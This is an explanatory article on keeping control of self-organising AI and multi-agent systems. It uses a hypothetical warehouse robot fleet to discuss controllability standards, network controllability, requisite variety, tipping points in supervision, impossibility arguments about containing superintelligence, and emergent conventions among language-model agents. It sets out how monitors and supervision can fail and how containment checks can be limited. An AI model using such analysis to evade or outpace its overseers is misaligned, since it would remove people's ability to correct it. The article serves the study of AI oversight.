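# Controlling AI systems that organise themselves: how control is lost and which constraints restore it

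## What it means to control a system that organises itself

A self-organising AI system consists of many agents that adjust to one another without anybody directing the whole. An agent is a unit that senses and acts on its own, such as a robot in a fleet, a signal controller in a traffic network, a trading algorithm in a market or a running AI model in a team that splits a job. Engineers build such systems because they cope with breakdowns and changing conditions that no designer foresaw. That adaptability also makes them hard to manage. Nobody wrote down the joint behaviour in advance, so when it goes wrong there may be no line of code to correct.

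Such a system usually has a manufacturer, which designs, trains or builds it and releases it, and an operator, which runs it from day to day and can step in on the spot. Either can lose the ability to steer the system without the other losing it.

### Twenty robots and two companies

In a hypothetical warehouse with four parallel aisles, twenty robots fetch bins from the shelves and carry them to packing tables. No dispatcher assigns routes. Each robot estimates how long a trip through each aisle takes, updates its estimates after every trip and every short message from a nearby robot, and takes the aisle with the lowest estimate. One company built the robots and trained their software, and another bought them and runs the warehouse.

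| | Manufacturer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | The software and its learning rule; the logs that robots upload overnight | Each robot's position and battery level, live; the floor itself, with its spills and stray pallets |
| Does not see | The floor as it is now | The travel-time estimates inside each robot |
| Can change | The learning rule, the range of the messages and the top speed, all by software update | Which orders enter the queue, which aisles the robots' map shows as open, and whether the robots have power |
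| Cannot change | Anything within the next few minutes | How a robot turns its estimates into a route |

The operator can close aisle 3 but cannot tell the system to send somewhat less traffic through it. The manufacturer could add that preference in the next update, but the traffic may have moved elsewhere by then.

### Why engineers gave up central planning

The idea of deliberately building machines that organise themselves is about 25 years old. In October 2001 IBM warned in a manifesto that software had grown so complex that even skilled staff would soon be unable to install, tune and maintain it. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), described the proposed remedy, in which administrators would supply high-level objectives and computers would configure, optimise, repair and defend themselves. Kephart and Chess saw no other option, because system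 architects could no longer anticipate how components would interact and were already leaving those interactions to be handled at run time. They expected software to take on decisions in stages, first collecting information for administrators, then advising them, and eventually making the lower-level decisions itself.

Organic Computing, named at a German workshop in November 2002, was a broader ambition than IBM's plan for data centres and took in cars, factories and traffic. Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2004) wrote in *Organic Computing* that engineers wanted a system to behave, within certain limits, in ways its developer had not planned. They called this a fundamental contradiction with top-down control and admitted that nobody yet knew how to resolve it. Their example was a learning traffic-light controller that tries, as a creative experiment, to turn all four lights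 green. Something has to keep that attempt from reaching the street, and one candidate was the observer/controller design, in which a separate layer supervises the self-organising parts.

The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded a national programme on the subject from 2005 to 2011. The project description, DFG's *SPP 1183*, called for methods to direct a system towards desired emergent behaviour and to detect and prevent undesirable behaviour. Progress lagged behind these aims. Würtz, Bellman and colleagues (2010) noted in *Special Issue on Organic Computing* that the three selected papers they introduced had all stayed within computer simulation. Fifteen years after the workshop, Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, still described "controlled self-organisation" as a somewhat contradictory requirement. They also explained that the programme's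 aim was robustness and that self-organisation was only a means to it, contrary to a common belief. By robustness they meant that a disturbed system returns quickly to an acceptable range of performance. The human user was to keep ultimate control throughout.

### Four properties that are easy to run together

In January 2006, a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, discussed the meanings of "self-organisation" and "emergence" at length. According to the summary, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Organic Computing* (2006), the participants narrowed the terms but did not reach a concise final definition. The terms "autonomy", "adaptation", "self-organisation" and "emergence" still overlap in ordinary use, which is a problem because each property creates a different difficulty for whoever controls the system.

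Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses its actions without instructions from outside. An airbag has a little autonomy because it fires on its own, but it doesn't learn or arrange anything and does exactly what its designer specified. This example comes from *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry by bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, which reserves the modern term for systems whose tasks are too complex to program situation by situation. Official definitions differ on whether an autonomous system must be able to change its own goal. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or domain of use without outside intervention. The German engineering academy acatech and the American standards institute NIST assume that people set the goal and the system works out how to reach it.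 The warehouse robots are autonomous only in this second sense, since they pick their routes but do not choose what they deliver. Tomforde and colleagues more usefully treat autonomy as a matter of degree, on a scale from complete outside control to none, and want systems that fall between the two ends.

Adaptation is a change in a system's parameters in response to its surroundings. A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary adapts every day, but the owner still chooses which of its suggested words to use. Tomforde and colleagues distinguish adaptation from self-organisation, which changes which components a system has and how they connect.

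Self-organisation is order that forms through interaction among the parts, with no part and no outsider directing the whole. De Wolf and Holvoet's *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (2005) allows such a system to receive data from outside, as long as the data contain no control instructions. Whether an act counts as external control therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When the warehouse staff close an aisle, they are making an internal adjustment if they count as part of the system, and exercising external control if they do not. PosoMAS's *Concept*, a page in a design guide for multi-agent software, uses the term more loosely. It distinguishes "weak" self-organisation, in which a central component inside the system creates the structure, from "strong" self-organisation, which has no such component. The robots are self-organised in the strong sense, which makes them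 harder to steer because there is no central component to instruct.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts specifies and that appears when they interact. It can occur without self-organisation. Müller-Schloer and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with a resonant frequency that neither the coil nor the capacitor has alone. Nothing in that circuit is autonomous, adapts or organises itself. Self-organisation can also occur without emergence. De Wolf and Holvoet describe a group of agents that organise themselves, but each agent carries a model of the global behaviour they are to achieve, so that behaviour is not emergent. Self-organisation does always involve some autonomy, because by definition it happens without outside direction.

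The warehouse example shows all four properties. Suppose that after a week the robots travel up aisles 1 and 2 and come back down aisles 3 and 4. No robot contains a one-way rule. The pattern settles because each robot avoids delay and oncoming robots cause delay. De Wolf and Holvoet write that the actions of the parts are controllable, but "the whole is not directly controllable". A central controller could steer the pattern only if it had a representation of the pattern, and the fleet is designed so that nothing in it has one.

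In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) write that nobody can deduce or explain emergent behaviour from the behaviour of single components. De Wolf and Holvoet are more careful. They call it a serious misunderstanding to think that the parts do not capture the collective behaviour at all, because it is implicit in the parts when they are studied in the context of the whole. This second view is more practical for a manufacturer, since a simulation of all twenty robots might reveal the one-way traffic, but testing a single robot in an empty hall never will. On either view, as Darius and colleagues warn, good behaviour by each component does not guarantee a good effect overall.

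### Controllability as a property of the machine

The most precise definition in an official document comes from the standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known by its number as TS 8200, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent. Two conditions have to hold:

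1. The system can represent its states to the controller, through internal parameters or observable characteristics, in such a way that the controller can control it.
2. The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these instructions change its state.

The first condition is slightly circular, because a system shows enough when it shows enough for control. This is probably deliberate, since a warehouse operator and a doctor using a diagnostic tool need to see different things, and a fixed list would suit neither.

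Instructions enter at control points, which ISO/IEC define as the parts of a system's interface where someone can apply a control. A control point may be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. In the warehouse, the operator's control points are the emergency stop and the open-or-closed setting for each aisle, and the manufacturer's is the update channel. The operator sees the floor, but only the manufacturer can alter the learning rule behind the traffic, and it learns about that traffic the next morning. ISO/IEC do not specify who does the controlling, so the two companies together may satisfy both conditions although neither does so alone.

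In the same document, a safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and ISO/IEC explicitly include uncertain states. This rule is demanding for a system that keeps producing arrangements nobody has seen before. On a plain reading, the one-way traffic is unsafe until somebody establishes what it leads to.

ISO/IEC define the narrower "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible control instructions. They list interrupted communication, defection of the system, limited resources and security among the possible reasons. A robot that keeps driving after its radio fails is in this state. A robot parked against a wall with a dead radio is too, because loss of control is enough to make a state unsafe even if nothing else has gone wrong. The definition does not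 cover cases where the operator cannot observe the system. If the operator's screen goes dark while the robots still obey every command, the first condition for controllability has failed, but the fleet is not in an out of control state.

The idea of a state is the hardest part to apply to a self-organising system. If the operator records only which aisle each robot is in, twenty robots in four aisles give 4²⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Counting only the number of robots in each aisle reduces this to 1,771, and a useful display would group these further, into something like "flowing" and "jammed". ISO/IEC expect designers to do this kind of grouping. They recommend states that mean something for the business, last long enough to be tested, can be observed by qualified people and can be entered through a set of defined operations. The one-way traffic meets the first three criteria but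 not the fourth, because no command produces it.

### Control as reaching a goal

A fleet can satisfy both of ISO/IEC's conditions and still fail the people who depend on it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines control as people's ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. For example, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

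They name four things that this ability requires, and the warehouse operator can lose any of them. The operator must be able to set and replace goals, but cannot do so if an urgent medical order comes in and the fleet has no priority setting. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a screen that runs ten minutes late breaks it. The operator also needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough different responses to match the disturbances that occur. An operator who can only open or close whole aisles may not have enough. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. Each robot shortens its own trip, while the company wants all orders out by noon, and these goals conflict when twenty short trips lead through the same aisle.

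Control in this sense is always relative to a person or group and to a goal. Chin and colleagues define it using a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system, meaning whatever one uses to pursue the goal. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. Someone is in control of g if f(g, s) is "yes" for at least one system available to them. They may control a goal without controlling one of its sub-goals. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing every sheep, and a delivery company gets its parcels to the door without deciding how each driver drives. Similarly, an operator who cannot choose the aisle for robot 7 may still be fully in control of meeting the noon deadline.

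Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec's view that outsiders can perturb a complex social system but never command it. They reply that the alternatives Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, come very close to control. If such steps reliably bring about what somebody wants, that person has imperfect but meaningful control. This matters for self-organising machines, which people can often influence only indirectly.

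Each definition can count a system as under control when the other does not. If the radio fails for an hour while the robots go on delivering every bin on time, the system is in an out of control state under ISO/IEC's definition, but the operator is still meeting the noon deadline. If every robot reports its position and obeys every command, but a jam keeps re-forming and no available command clears it, ISO/IEC's two conditions hold, but the operator has lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense. No robot in that jam has taken control, and Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control to an AI system without the system gaining any.

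ISO/IEC's definition is easier to test, since an engineer can send a stop command and see whether the robot stops. Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the circumstances and on whoever sets the goal, so whether an operator has control can depend on the contract. If the robots get 97 per cent of orders out by noon, the operator has lost control if the contract requires 99 per cent, but not if it requires 95. However, a test of the command channel will not detect the jam, which is the kind of failure that self-organisation makes likely.

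### Limits that nobody can steer within

Containment is more modest than control. It means keeping a system's actions and effects within limits set in advance. A wall around the warehouse floor contains the robots, as does a governor that caps each motor's speed. Containment doesn't require either of ISO/IEC's conditions to hold. The wall stops even a robot that sends no reports and obeys no commands, so containment remains possible after control is lost.

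Containment gives the operator no influence over what happens within the limits it sets. A rule that blocks four green lights protects the crossing, but it does not let the city decide which road's traffic should go first. In Chin and colleagues' terms, containment secures one goal, fixed beforehand, without providing the ability to set another. Conversely, an operator who could send any robot anywhere by remote command would have excellent control but no containment, and a mistyped destination might send a robot through the loading door.

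Fixed limits also cover only the harms that their designers anticipated. For example, twenty robots that never leave the floor or exceed walking pace can still queue for an hour in front of a fire exit if the shortest route ends there and no limit keeps them away from the door.

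## Why self-organisation weakens control

The warehouse robots can block a fire exit because no designer decided where they should queue. The manufacturer left that to the robots, along with which aisle to take and when to turn back.

### Decisions left to run time

Engineers delegate like this on purpose. *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* (Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, 2015) describes delegated decisions that range from single parameter settings to the models a system uses to decide. Engineers delegate these decisions because the situation space, which contains every condition the system may meet, and the configuration space, which contains every setting it could adopt, are too large to search in advance. In a smart home, for example, a sound system may use movement detectors to locate the listener and adjust its loudspeakers to suit. If someone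 later installs infra-red sensors, the old controller may misread their signals and play music to a pet. The system's maker could not have tested for this if the sensors did not yet exist.

Testing normally compares what a machine does with what its specification requires. A conventional heating controller follows a control law, a formula that turns the measured temperature into a heater setting. An engineer can use the formula to work out whether the room will settle at 20 degrees. A system that learns its responses while running has no such formula. Kantert and colleagues concede that its good behaviour "cannot be proven", although they add that such systems work well in changing environments. The warehouse manufacturer can still check whether the orders leave by noon, but if they don't, its engineers may find no deviation from the design. Every robot in front of the fire exit took the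 route with the lowest estimated time, as its software prescribes.

Safety engineers have a method for analysing accidents in which every component works as intended, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the system's control structure, showing who controls what. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to AI for a simple arrangement of controller and controlled process. It leaves systems with several AI agents, and systems with no single controller, to later work. Such systems are harder to diagram. In the warehouse fleet, for example, each of the twenty controllers is also part of the traffic that the other nineteen respond to.

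### Too few places to push

Suppose the operator did know how the fleet should behave at every moment. The available commands might still be too few to bring that behaviour about. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has had a test for this since 1963. It starts from a linear model:

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the state of each of N robots, for instance how many metres each has moved from its parking place, and x′ is the rate at which those numbers change. The matrix A records how strongly each robot influences every other. The input u contains the outside commands, and B records which robots receive them. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) calls such a system controllable if some input can move it from any starting state to any chosen state in finite time. This is much stricter than ISO/IEC's definition, which only requires instructions to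 change the state.

The test comes from the engineer Rudolf Kalman. The matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B are placed side by side to form one large matrix, and the system is controllable if and only if the rank of that matrix, the number of independent directions among its columns, is N. B shows what a command moves directly, AB shows what it moves through one link of the network, and A²B shows what it moves through two. If the rank is less than N, no sequence of commands can move the system in the missing directions, whatever the timing.

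The two networks below show how the links between robots affect the operator's control. Each has three robots, every link has strength 1, and the operator commands only robot 1.

| | Chain: 1→2→3 | Star: 1→2 and 1→3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | x₁′ = u, x₂′ = x₁, x₃′ = x₂ | x₁′ = u, x₂′ = x₁, x₃′ = x₁ |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| AB | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| A²B | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Rank | 3, controllable | 2, not controllable |

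In the chain, the command reaches robot 3 only through robot 2, and the operator can use that lag to place each robot where it should be. In the star, robots 2 and 3 receive the same influence at the same time, so the difference x₂ − x₃ never changes. If they start one metre apart, they stay one metre apart whatever robot 1 does. Unequal link strengths don't help, because then a weighted difference stays fixed. The operator needs a second command, wired to robot 2 or robot 3.

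For a larger network, the practical question is how many separate commands it needs. Trying every possible set of twenty robots would take about a million rank tests, and engineers often don't know the link strengths anyway. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, applied a theorem that needs only the wiring diagram. It uses a matching, which is a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If the largest matching contains |M*| links, the smallest number of driver nodes, meaning nodes that must each receive a command of their own, is

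N_D = max{N − |M*|, 1}

Both of the chain's links fit into one matching, so it needs 3 − 2 = 1 driver node. The star's two links start at the same node, so a matching can include only one of them, and the star needs 3 − 1 = 2. The difference grows with the number of robots. Twenty robots in a line, each following the one in front, need one driver node, while a group of one leader and nineteen direct followers needs nineteen.

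Liu, Slotine and Barabási then applied the formula to real networks. Sparse networks with very uneven numbers of links were the hardest to control, while dense, even networks needed only a few driver nodes. According to MIT News, about 80 per cent of the nodes in gene regulatory networks would need direct control, compared with about 10 per cent in networks of neurons. The driver nodes also tended not to be the best-connected nodes. In the star, for example, a command to the hub moves all the other nodes but cannot steer them separately. For random networks with a large average number of links per node, k, Liu and Barabási give an approximate rule that the share of driver nodes shrinks as e^(−k/2). Adding ten links per node therefore cuts the share by a factor of about 150.

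More communication among the warehouse robots may not be enough to restore control, because each robot exchanges messages only with those nearby. Their network is therefore sparse, and A changes by the minute. A set of driver nodes that was sufficient at nine o'clock may no longer be sufficient at ten.

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, accepted the mathematics of the 2011 paper but disputed what it showed. The 2011 model assumes that a node keeps its state when nothing acts on it, unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Real components rarely behave that way. A neuron without input returns to its resting activity, and molecules in a cell break down. Cowan and colleagues therefore gave each node a term −pᵢxᵢ, which pulls it back to rest at its own rate pᵢ. This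 term is mathematically a link from the node to itself. The N self-links form a matching that covers every node, so the driver-node formula gives N_D = 1 for any network.

Cowan and colleagues called such a result "neither reasonable nor practical" and took it as a reason to doubt this way of using the theory, not as evidence that real networks are easy to control. Part of the problem, as Nepusz and Vicsek (2011) point out in *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks*, is that the formula counts independent signals, and the one remaining signal may have to be connected to every node. In the warehouse, that would mean one driver node but a receiver on each of the twenty robots.

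There is a further difficulty for fleets. Both the 2011 result and the objection to it hold for almost all values of the link strengths and decay rates, with exceptions so rare that numbers picked at random would never hit them. A factory does not pick numbers at random, though. It tries to make every robot the same. Suppose robots 2 and 3 in the star now return to rest at rates p₂ and p₃. The difference between them then follows

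(x₂ − x₃)′ = −p₂(x₂ − x₃) + (p₃ − p₂)x₃

If the robots are identical, the last term is zero. No command to robot 1 can then affect how the difference fades, so the objection doesn't change the result for identical robots. If p₂ is 1 and p₃ is 1.01, the rank rises to 3 and the star passes Kalman's test. Yet to hold the two robots one metre apart, the operator has to send them 101 and 100 metres from their parking places. Cowan and colleagues call such systems "almost uncontrollable" and think it matters more whether a system is almost uncontrollable than whether it passes the test, because the necessary input may be excessively large.

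Identical links cause the same problem. If twenty robots all influence one another and every link has a different strength, the driver-node formula gives 1. Liu and Barabási show that when all the strengths are equal, the number of driver nodes actually needed is N − 1, or 19.

Reaching a state is also easier than staying in it. Cowan and colleagues note that holding several quantities at chosen values requires at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. An operator with one control point may therefore be able to bring the fleet into a given arrangement for an instant but not keep it there.

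How much a missing direction matters depends on the goal. The operator of the star can still move robots 2 and 3 together, which is enough if meeting the noon deadline depends only on how many robots are working in a zone. But if the two robots are blocking each other in an aisle, the operator needs to move them separately, which this network doesn't allow.

### Fewer responses than disturbances

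An operator who can reach every state still has to find the right response each time something goes wrong. Ashby's law of requisite variety, set out in a 1956 textbook, limits how well anyone can do this. A disturbance occurs, the controller picks a response, and together they determine the outcome. The law assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes, so each response can produce the outcome the controller wants for only one disturbance.

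In a simple example, a controller faces eight disturbances, numbered 0 to 7, and has four responses, numbered 0 to 3. The outcome is the disturbance minus the response. For disturbances 0 to 3, the controller can choose the matching response and always get outcome 0. For disturbances 4 to 7, no response is large enough to do this, and the best it can do is subtract 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively, which always gives outcome 4. With eight disturbances and four responses, at least 8 ÷ 4 = 2 outcomes remain, however the controller chooses its responses. Measured in bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3, the responses remove at most 2, and at least 1 remains.

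The warehouse operator can open or close each of four aisles, which gives 16 settings, or 4 bits. The fleet has 4²⁰ possible arrangements, or 40 bits. This comparison overstates the problem, because the law counts only differences that change an outcome someone cares about. But the gap still widens as the fleet grows, because each additional robot adds 2 bits to what the fleet can do while the operator's controls stay the same.

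Each robot has many responses of its own, such as steering round a spilled pallet without asking anyone, so the fleet copes well with small problems. The operator has too few responses, but this becomes apparent only when twenty robots each respond sensibly to what is around them and together cause a jam.

An emergency stop gets round the law by using the assumption about outcomes. Whatever the disturbance, the outcome is the same: the fleet stands still. One response therefore covers every disturbance, but the fleet delivers nothing while it is stopped.

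### Small changes with large effects

The limits described so far would apply even to a system that changed smoothly, but self-organising systems often do not, because each part adapts to others that are adapting too. Tomforde, Hähner and colleagues warn in *Engineering and Mastering Interwoven Systems* that when one system changes its behaviour and its neighbours have to adjust, the combined system can easily start to oscillate and become uncontrollable.

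Suppose only aisles 1 and 2 are open, with twelve robots in the first and eight in the second. All twenty receive this count at the same moment and choose the emptier aisle. Aisle 2 then holds twenty robots, so after the next count they all move to aisle 1. Each robot chooses correctly given the information it has, but the choice turns out wrong because all the others make it too. Kantert and colleagues describe the general problem as a "self-referential" fitness landscape, in which a system that moves towards the best setting changes which setting is best. They name highly automated stock trading as an example of coupled systems that can become unstable in this way.

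An oscillation is at least easy to see. A system can also remain calm while conditions slowly worsen and then change all at once. The condition at which this happens is a tipping point. Beyond it, the state in which the system had been resting no longer exists, so the system moves to a different one, often far away. The textbook equation is

x′ = r + x − x³

Let x be congestion, measured from a midpoint so that negative values mean free-flowing traffic, and let r be the number of incoming orders. When r is between about −0.385 and 0.385, the equation has two stable states, one flowing and one jammed. If r rises slowly from a low value, congestion increases gradually until r reaches 0.385, where the flowing state disappears and x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. Removing the last few orders does not undo the jump, because the jammed state is still stable at r = 0.38. Traffic flows again only after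 r drops below −0.385. Mathematicians call this dependence on history hysteresis.

Hysteresis means that an operator's command can lose its effect. Withdrawing one robot might prevent a traffic jam but do nothing to clear it once it has formed. Experience is also a poor guide to when a jam will form, because each of the previous hundred small increases in load had very little effect.

Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues (2016), in *An Organic Computing Perspective on Self-Improving System Interweaving at Runtime*, collect outages in which unplanned connections led to sudden failure. In 2007, a Microsoft update made many Windows computers restart at about the same time. Skype, the internet telephone service, ran partly on its users' computers, so it lost capacity just as those computers came back and tried to log in. The flood of requests also overwhelmed the network's automatic repair routines,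 and the service was down for about two days. In February 2009, Google took a European data centre out of service for routine maintenance. The software that shifted its load to other centres tried to keep each user's mail near that user, which overloaded one centre after another and made Gmail unavailable for about 150 minutes.

Neither outage involved AI. Both were abrupt, and Skype's lasted far longer than the restarts that triggered it, which is consistent with hysteresis. But a long repair would look the same from outside. Establishing a tipping point in the strict sense would require showing that the network had two stable states under the same load.

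### A tipping point in supervision itself

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the people and machinery that supervise an AI system. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states, such as the tipping point above. Li and Lu argue that a system's abilities appear through one bifurcation and control over it disappears through another, so a system can become more capable without becoming more controllable. By controllability they mean whether an outside gate can reliably allow or refuse the system's actions. They do not address Kalman's question of whether the system can be steered to a chosen state.

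Their model of the gate builds on Ashby's law. Let V_a be the variety of behaviour that the system shows, in bits, and V_c the variety that its supervisors can tell apart. The gate holds while V_c is larger. Supervisors gain discernment at a rate ρu, where u is the effort put in and ρ is how productive that effort is. They lose it at a rate μ as staff leave and standards drift. Once V_c falls below V_a, a further loss γ₀ sets in, because supervision that no longer keeps up begins to lose its effect altogether. If this extra loss switches on sharply, the model becomes

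V_c′ = ρu − μV_c, while V_c is above V_a

V_c′ = ρu − (μ + γ₀)V_c, once V_c is below V_a

As a hypothetical example, let V_a be 10 bits, let μ and γ₀ both be 0.1 a month, and let the supervisors gain 1.5 bits a month. If they start above 10 bits, they settle at 1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15 bits and keep control. If a bad quarter pushes them below 10 bits, they fall to 1.5 ÷ 0.2 = 7.5 bits and stay there, even though they still gain 1.5 bits a month. They need to gain more than 1 bit a month to keep control, but more than 2 bits a month to regain it.

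All of this depends on the extra loss γ₀. If γ₀ were zero, a team that fell behind would recover by itself. Li and Lu offer little evidence that the loss exists in the form they give it. Their best data concern how thin supervision is, and a shortage of reviewers does not in itself establish a tipping point. In two randomised trials of journal reviewers, a single reviewer caught roughly 21 to 30 per cent of errors, so it would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers to miss only 5 per cent. Li and Lu then looked at 60 accepted code changes from each of four large open-source projects and found an average of about 1.3 reviewers per change. These projects fall far short of that target if code reviewers catch errors at the same rate as reviewers of medical papers, which nobody has shown.

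Li and Lu also ran their statistical procedure on a standard computer model of a magnet, where it placed the known transition at 2.256 instead of the exact 2.269. This shows that the procedure can recognise a transition in physics, but the test involved no supervisors. The theory also predicts that the cost of supervision grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks a system may perform. Li and Lu acknowledge that measured audit costs grow faster, as a power of scope, so the formula will underestimate the cost for large systems.

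Ability and control are less independent than Li and Lu's main claim suggests. In their formula, V_a = log₂(1 + MS), V_a is the variety of the system's behaviour, M is the number of tasks and S is the system's capability on a scale from 0 to 1. A more capable system therefore behaves in more varied ways and needs more supervision, which makes it harder to control, until S reaches its maximum.

Adding a control can itself make a network unstable. One simulation used random networks in which some links damp activity, and held part of each network within fixed bounds, as a gate would. In 10 of 4,000 cases, a stable network became unstable because the gate had cut a damping loop. The effect is rare in random networks, and nobody knows how common it is in engineered ones.

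Li and Lu offer a precise hypothesis about how supervision might collapse, but they write that none of their claims "has yet been verified on a real system". Testing the tipping point would require a workplace that records how much a system produces, how much of it people inspect and how much effort the inspection takes.

### Arguments that control is impossible

Some authors argue that control of advanced technology is impossible in principle, which is a much stronger claim than that it is difficult.

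In *When Humans Using the IT Artifact Becomes IT Using the Human Artifact*, Demetis and Lee (2018) use systems theory to argue that technology has become a system in its own right, whose parts respond to one another, and that people have become components it shapes and uses. Their main example is the Flash Crash, the sudden stock market collapse of May 2010. The argument is persuasive as a description of who reacts to whom when algorithms trade in milliseconds, but it does not prove that control is impossible. If behaviour emerges from interaction, nobody can set it by setting each part separately, but people may still be able to limit it. An exchange that can suspend trading, for example, has a control point even if its staff understand little about how the algorithms behave.

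In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He observes that researchers usually check whether a problem is solvable before investing in solutions, but that nobody has done this for controlling highly capable machines. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution for it would also work for easier cases. The easier cases may still be solvable even if the hardest is not, and he leaves them to future work. He grants that some control is probably possible in some situations, and that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable", since anyone can verify its source code.

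Yampolskiy holds that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake. Most engineers have a different standard of success. In a warehouse or a traffic network, they normally aim for partial safety, and a control that prevents 99 jams in 100 is worth having. Yampolskiy's claim that several AIs are harder to make safe than one bears directly on self-organising systems. He treats the case of a single AI as a simplification.

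*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) makes the most formal argument. It argues that harm is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. The argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether running it would cause harm. Take any program T that is harmless in itself, and write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. Since this works for every T, the checker would do what Turing proved impossible, and so it cannot exist.

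Li and Lu cite a 2026 extension of this result to systems that rewrite their own code. If such a system can run any program, no verifier can meet three requirements at once: always reach an answer, never approve an unsafe system, and recognise every safe one.

The proofs are sound, but they apply to checkers that must handle arbitrary programs. An engineer has to check only one program and can write it to be easy to check. If the engineer adds a counter that halts the combined program above after at most 1,000 steps, the question becomes decidable, because one can run the program in a sealed test environment until it halts and observe what it does. The engineer can also have the checker reject any program it cannot classify, so that it rejects some harmless programs but never approves a harmful one.

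Engineers can often avoid checking the complicated part. The learning traffic-light controller that tries to turn all four lights green may be impossible to analyse, but if its commands pass through a simple relay that blocks four greens, the engineer only has to check the relay to rule out that outcome. Four lights that are each red or green have 16 combinations, which a person can check in a few minutes. The result holds whatever the controller learns later, provided that the relay works and nothing bypasses it.

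This reply applies only to properties that can be stated exactly, such as "never four greens" but not "never harms anyone". It is also limited by the number of arrangements to check, which is a bigger problem for a self-organising fleet than undecidability. A computer that checks a million arrangements a second would need nearly 13 days for the 4²⁰ arrangements of twenty robots. For forty robots it would need about 38 billion years, and including the travel-time estimates stored in each robot would add to that. Engineers can shorten the search by grouping similar arrangements, but it is far easier to check the governor that caps each robot's speed, which works the same way whether the fleet has twenty robots or forty.

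## Unplanned coordination among AI agents

Warehouse robots can exchange little more than travel times, but agents built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) exchange ordinary sentences and computer code. One agent can pass a habit, a trick or an order to another. Behaviour that nobody specified can therefore spread through a group, and tests of single agents may miss it.

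### A vocabulary that nobody chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied unplanned coordination with a guessing game. They set up populations of 24 copies of one language model and repeatedly paired two agents at random. Each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five games, but its instructions did not mention a larger group.

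With each of the four models tested, the whole population ended up using one letter, although the game rewarded agreement only within a pair. This happened within about 15 rounds for three of the models, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

When Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M, the populations tended to settle on M, even though agents with an empty memory chose each letter about equally often. Agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 first show the preference in their third game, when they choose M about 56 per cent of the time. The bias comes from how the model responds to failure. An agent that has tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, goes back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while one that failed with Q and then M goes back to Q in only 45 per cent.

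The bias is therefore implicit in the single agent, as De Wolf and Holvoet would expect, but a tester can find it only by giving the agent the right history. With five remembered games, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories for two letters and 100⁵, or ten billion, for ten letters.

Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and introduced agents that always gave the other one. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the group's choice. Among the language models, the necessary share ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Replacing the favoured letter took more agents. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it even without such agents.

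All the agents in each of these simple populations were copies of one model, they met at random, and nothing depended on the letters. Critics also argued that such results can't be distinguished from data leakage, because a model might have read about this well-known game in training and be replaying it. Ashery's group answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but granted that more work is needed. The objection is stronger against the finding that agents reached agreement, which the published theory of the game predicts, than against the finding that they were biased toward M. In that theory every letter is equally likely to win, so a model replaying it would be unlikely to produce a preference for M.

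### How a cheat spreads

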